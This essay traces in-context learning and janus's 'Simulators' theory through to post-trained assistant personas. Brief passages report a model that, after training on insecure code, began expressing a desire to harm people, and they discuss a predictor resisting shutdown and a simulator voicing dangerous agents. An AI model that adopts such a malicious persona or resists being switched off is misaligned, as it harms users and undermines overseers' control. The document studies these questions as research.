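Their results on learning heads are less relevant to the dispute than the name suggests, because a learning head may simply be applying knowledge from training. Their definition of task learning includes matching an enthusiastic review to "positive", even though the model had already learned in training what both the review and the word meant.

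### Learning a language from its grammar

Unlike French, Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has hardly any written texts. When earlier researchers put a Kalamang grammar and word list into prompts, models translated fairly well, though not as well as a person with the same materials. Aycock and colleagues (2024) found that the models relied mainly on the example translations in the grammar and got much less from its explanations. These examples supply words and forms that the models could hardly have got anywhere else.

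Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, tested translation without giving models any sample translations. They generated pairs of artificial languages with new vocabularies, so no model could have seen them in training. Each prompt contained a sentence to translate and a grammar, a set of paired rules that build matching sentences in both languages. A rule might put the verb before its object in one language and after it in the other. A translation counted as correct only if every word was right.

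GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were almost perfect on the shortest sentences and smallest grammars. Their accuracy fell with longer sentences, and it fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules a human language might need. The order of subject, verb and object made little difference, so the models could rearrange sentences by following the rules. GPT-5 often chose the wrong word from the target vocabulary or left a word untranslated. It got nothing right when the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, although the underlying grammar was no harder.

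This is task learning from a 0-shot prompt, because the mapping between the languages was new and the models got it from the prompt alone. Training had given them the more general skill of applying written rules, though the failure with vowel marks suggests that even this skill depends on how familiar the symbols are. The presence of examples is therefore a poor sign of whether a model is learning, since it can learn a new skill from a grammar without any examples, while French examples can simply locate a skill it already has. janus's word "interpreter" fits learning from a grammar surprisingly well, since the model is carrying out instructions it has just been given.

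### Model size and type of task

The gap between 0-shot and few-shot scores widens as models get larger, and Brown and colleagues thought this might show that larger models learn better from prompts. Larger models can also be better at locating tasks they already know. Xie and colleagues compared two toy models that predicted ordinary text equally well. With 64 examples in each prompt, the smaller model answered 81 per cent of prompts correctly and the larger 85 per cent. Every concept in those prompts came from training, so the larger model was only better at finding the right one.

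Studies from 2023 more directly supported the idea that larger models learn more from examples. Wei and colleagues found that large models could follow reversed labels in a prompt, while small ones kept to the labels' usual meanings. Pan and colleagues found that task learning improved with larger models and more examples, but task recognition did not. Fang and colleagues later did not find this trend when they substituted words. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B model on both versions of their test, but it gained no more from the fixed code than the 8B model did. Size may help more with learning new meanings for two labels than with learning a code for hundreds of words.

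The type of task makes a clearer difference. In models from Babbage to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, examples mostly locate the task when it is translation between well-documented languages or classification with ordinary labels. Models also learn from the prompt when it contains a rule they could not have learned in training. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this learning added only a few points to accuracy on substituted words. GPT-5, a much more capable model given an easier kind of rule, learned a small artificial language well enough to translate short sentences almost without error.

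## From locating tasks to simulating authors

GPT-3 has no list of tasks in which a prompt could locate the right one. It learned to translate and sort from text in which people had done both, and Reynolds and McDonell described what it approximates as "how humans write". A good prompt is therefore a text that a human writer would probably continue by doing the task.

To predict a conversation between two physicists, a model needs some grasp of physics and of how physicists talk, in addition to grammar. So a prompt can pick out a writer, a character or a scene as well as a task. In 2022, janus developed this idea into a general account of language models as simulators.

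### Naming, demonstrating and invoking

Reynolds and McDonell described three ways to tell GPT-3 what to do. The simplest is a signifier, which names the task, as in "rephrase this paragraph so that a 2nd grader can understand it". The simple colon prompt is also a signifier.

A user can also demonstrate the task with solved examples. Two dates rewritten as "4.iii.21" and "9.xi.20" show a house style faster than a description would. Reynolds and McDonell thought demonstrations work because people often write lists that repeat one operation on different items, and GPT-3 has learned to continue them.

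A prompt can also invoke a character or situation that implies the wanted behaviour, which Reynolds and McDonell called a *memetic proxy*. Someone with a moral question could ask what Gandhi would say, without listing the principles the answer should follow. Reynolds and McDonell expected a scene between a teacher and a student to produce thorough, simple explanations and frank corrections more reliably than a direct request for them, because readers already associate those qualities with a good teacher. Given the direct request, GPT-3 might write a comic dialogue in which one speaker is always wrong and the other grows increasingly exasperated.

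### Ruling out the wrong continuation

GPT-3 may respond to a request to translate French by writing more French, and Reynolds and McDonell compared several ways of preventing this. A line break after the French sentence helps, but the passage might itself run over several lines. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence" helps more, and so do quotation marks, though the passage might itself contain quoted dialogue. They considered layouts like the simple colon prompt the most reliable.

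A human translator would not need such precautions. Reynolds and McDonell explained the difference by noting that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways *any* person might continue the text, and they compared the model to a "superposition of authors". If a prompt reads "My favourite season is", one sample may sound like a skier and the next like a child on holiday. Both are plausible, but together they don't represent one person's opinion. We can also treat the Bayesian average over possible tasks as an average over possible authors, and a more specific prompt leaves fewer possible authors.

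### Room to work out an answer

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, a single pass through its network. If a test requires the first token to be the answer, such as a letter from A to E, the model must solve the whole problem in that pass. Reynolds and McDonell suspected this was partly why GPT-3 barely beat random guessing in some subjects of a large multiple-choice exam. If the model writes out intermediate steps first, it can use them in later passes.

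Others had already guided GPT-3 through maths problems in conversation. Reynolds and McDonell wanted a prompt that worked without a human guide, and proposed "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." This applied the idea of task location to reasoning. They thought GPT-3 already knew many procedures for solving problems, so the prompt only had to signal that it should use one.

Their sample outputs are mixed. For *f*(*x*) = *x* × *x*, they asked GPT-3 for *f*(*f*(3)), which is 81. It gave 27 in its first line of working, then correctly found that *f*(3) is 9, but still concluded 27. The paper warns elsewhere that once a model has given an answer, further reasoning only rationalises it, and this looks like a small example. On a word-analogy question, the same sentence produced a sensible four-step plan, but janus later reported that GPT-3 followed the plan and got the wrong answer.

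Reynolds and McDonell published no scores for the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) provides much better evidence that such a prompt works. It tested the very similar "Let's think step by step" on standard benchmarks and found large gains in arithmetic.

Another of their templates tells a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that will "render a simulation of an expert" to answer the user's question. GPT-3 fills in who the expert should be. When the question was how to make advanced AI safe, it named Elon Musk. So the template has the model choose the author it simulates, and already describes this as simulation.

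### The simulator and what it simulates

janus published "Simulators" in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. It was aimed at researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the field's pioneers had imagined three kinds of AI: agents that pursue a built-in goal, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that a base model is none of these, although it can produce text that reads like the work of any of them.

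The argument starts from how training scores the model. For each token, the penalty is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose "tea" follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives it 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, because its penalty is very large whenever the word is "coffee". The model gets the lowest average penalty by matching the true frequencies. janus called this the *simulation objective*. It rewards realism, so if people usually get a fact wrong in a certain kind of document, the model does best by predicting the mistake.

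A story, an argument or a Python session generated from these probabilities will unfold roughly as a real one might. janus called the model the *simulator*, and anything it produces in text a *simulacrum*. The analogy is to physics, whose laws govern both a student who fails an exam and one who passes. A failed exam is therefore evidence about the student rather than the laws. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is evidence about the character that one prompt produced, and a different prompt may produce a character who knows the answer.

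### Why question-answering tests mislead

janus used this distinction to return to OpenAI's few-shot tests. Researchers, janus thought, were treating GPT-3 as an oracle out of habit from supervised learning, and so made two assumptions: that training had optimised the model to answer correctly, and that a task consists of separate questions, each with a correct answer.

janus challenged the first assumption by pointing out that a realistic continuation of a question may be a wrong answer or more questions. A few-shot prompt avoids this problem by showing a list of correct answers, which will probably continue with another correct one. But no prompt is guaranteed to elicit the model's best performance. Astral Codex Ten retells janus's story of a user who got a poor answer from GPT, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer. janus warned that underestimating models in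 this way would become more dangerous as they became more capable.

Against the second, janus observed that training sets no fixed boundary between question and answer. From the sentence "The answer is a question", a model learns to predict "answer" after "The", then "is" after "The answer", and so on, so each answer becomes part of the next question. The model can therefore work towards a result over many steps, which a test that demands an immediate answer doesn't measure. janus repeated the 2021 warning that a premature answer can turn everything after it into rationalisation.

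### What was new in 2022

In "Simulators", janus repeated the earlier complaint that OpenAI's few-shot prompts had often been unnecessary. A footnote cites the 0-shot results and the Python sorting prompt as evidence that tests had underestimated GPT-3. The footnote gives the sorting gain as 400 per cent, but the rise from 28 to 76 per cent on five-item lists is a gain of about 170 per cent. The larger figure may come from longer lists.

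The experiments did not lead janus to the simulator theory, though. janus wrote that the word "simulator" came naturally after many hours of generating text with GPT-3, in sessions that ran to hundreds of pages. One can also accept that examples mainly locate the task of translation without believing anything about simulated authors.

The main new claims were about agency. janus argued that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals, and with any skill up to the model's own limit, without sharing those goals. janus called this the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. For example, a model can write both a detective and a murderer without adopting either character's goals.

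janus also argued that predictive training gives a model no reason to seek influence over the world. An agent that *wanted* to predict text well might try to make the world's text more predictable, or resist being switched off. But during this training GPT-3 only assigns probabilities to text that already exists. It never writes anything whose consequences could lower its penalty, so training doesn't reward such plans. The argument assumes that the trained model really is just a predictor, and janus listed this as an open problem.

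Scott Alexander noted that a harmless simulator can still simulate a dangerous agent. He wasn't sure that simulator theory offered any useful insight into alignment beyond what researchers would get from thinking about agents directly.

### Is "simulator" just another word for "predictor"?

Some readers thought the term added little to "next-token predictor", and that researchers should think about what is in the training data instead of a general idea of simulating the world. Defenders replied that the term reflects an important fact about the data, that many different people wrote it, so a base model's knowledge and goals should change with the kind of writer a prompt suggests. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also looks ahead, but nobody can give it the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue in his style.

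A more serious objection is that much of the work inside a model must be ordinary problem-solving, with no simulated writer behind it. The critic who raised it gave the example of a web page that prints a hash followed by the original text. A hash is a scrambled code computed from a text, easy to produce but practically impossible to reverse. Whoever made the page had the original first, but a model that has seen only the hash would have to crack the code to predict what comes next, so simulating that person's thoughts doesn't help.

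Defenders answered that janus was describing how the text develops, one token at a time, and made no claim about how the model computes each token. On this reading, a base model will probably write what the most likely source of the prompt would have written next. This answers the objection, but it leaves a more modest theory that helps predict what a base model will write without explaining how it does so. Even these predictions can fail, since large models know more than any one human author.

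### One character instead of many

Both the 2021 thesis and "Simulators" describe base models. Developers now put nearly every model through *post-training*, which rewards it for good replies in conversation. The compiler of janus's printed essays wrote that post-training "foiled some of Janus's old frameworks" because it anchors the model to one stable personality.

Training a model as an assistant also makes prompts much easier to write. An assistant has learned that a reply carries out the request, so "Translate French to English" now reliably gets a translation. Exact wording matters less than it did, and one sceptic of the simulator view takes this as a sign that models have moved away from their original training.

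Scott Alexander at first thought that ChatGPT had stopped being a simulator. A remark by nostalgebraist convinced him that it was still simulating, but that post-training had restricted it to one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, develops this view and credits janus and nostalgebraist among its sources. It proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

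An early version of the Assistant was created with only a few-shot prompt. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed 14 conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the base model continued in the same manner. The conversations located a character, much as example pairs of translated sentences locate the task of translation.

Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training examples also act as evidence about who the Assistant is. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. A malicious programmer is more likely to write such code than an honest one, so the training made a malicious character more probable. When the requests openly asked for insecure code, the model's wider behaviour did not change in this way, since an obliging programmer would also write it. Wang and colleagues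 examined GPT-4o after similar training and found that the internal feature that most strongly controls the bad behaviour also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

Post-trained models can behave like base models outside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it produced the rest of a data file in which that sentence might have appeared.

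Another of their tests is harder to explain as pure prediction. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task Claude likes (a probability puzzle) and one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water), and they cut the message off just before the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, the coin landed on the side that assigned the puzzle 88 per cent of the time and on the other side 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may be affecting the text the model writes for other speakers, or the model itself may have acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which.

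The dispute over locating and learning also applies to post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. They cite another in which small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

### How well defined is the Assistant?

A prompt that invokes Gandhi can rely on everything people have written about him. The first AI assistants had no such record, which is a central point of nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025). According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the training data contained no examples of a helpful AI assistant, so the model had to fill in most of the character itself. Later models learned from what people had written about earlier ones. In a reply to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist kept janus's distinction between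 simulator and simulacrum and urged developers to write the character deliberately and in full.

More capable models have not clearly solved the problem. nostalgebraist, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, reports that assistants' personalities seem to be getting less coherent as the models improve. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, did not find that thinking of the Assistant as a character became a worse guide to its behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. Both judgements are informal. Marks and colleagues accept that the approach could become less useful with still more post-training, particularly if developers train AI for work unlike anything a human character does, such as running hundreds of factories at once.
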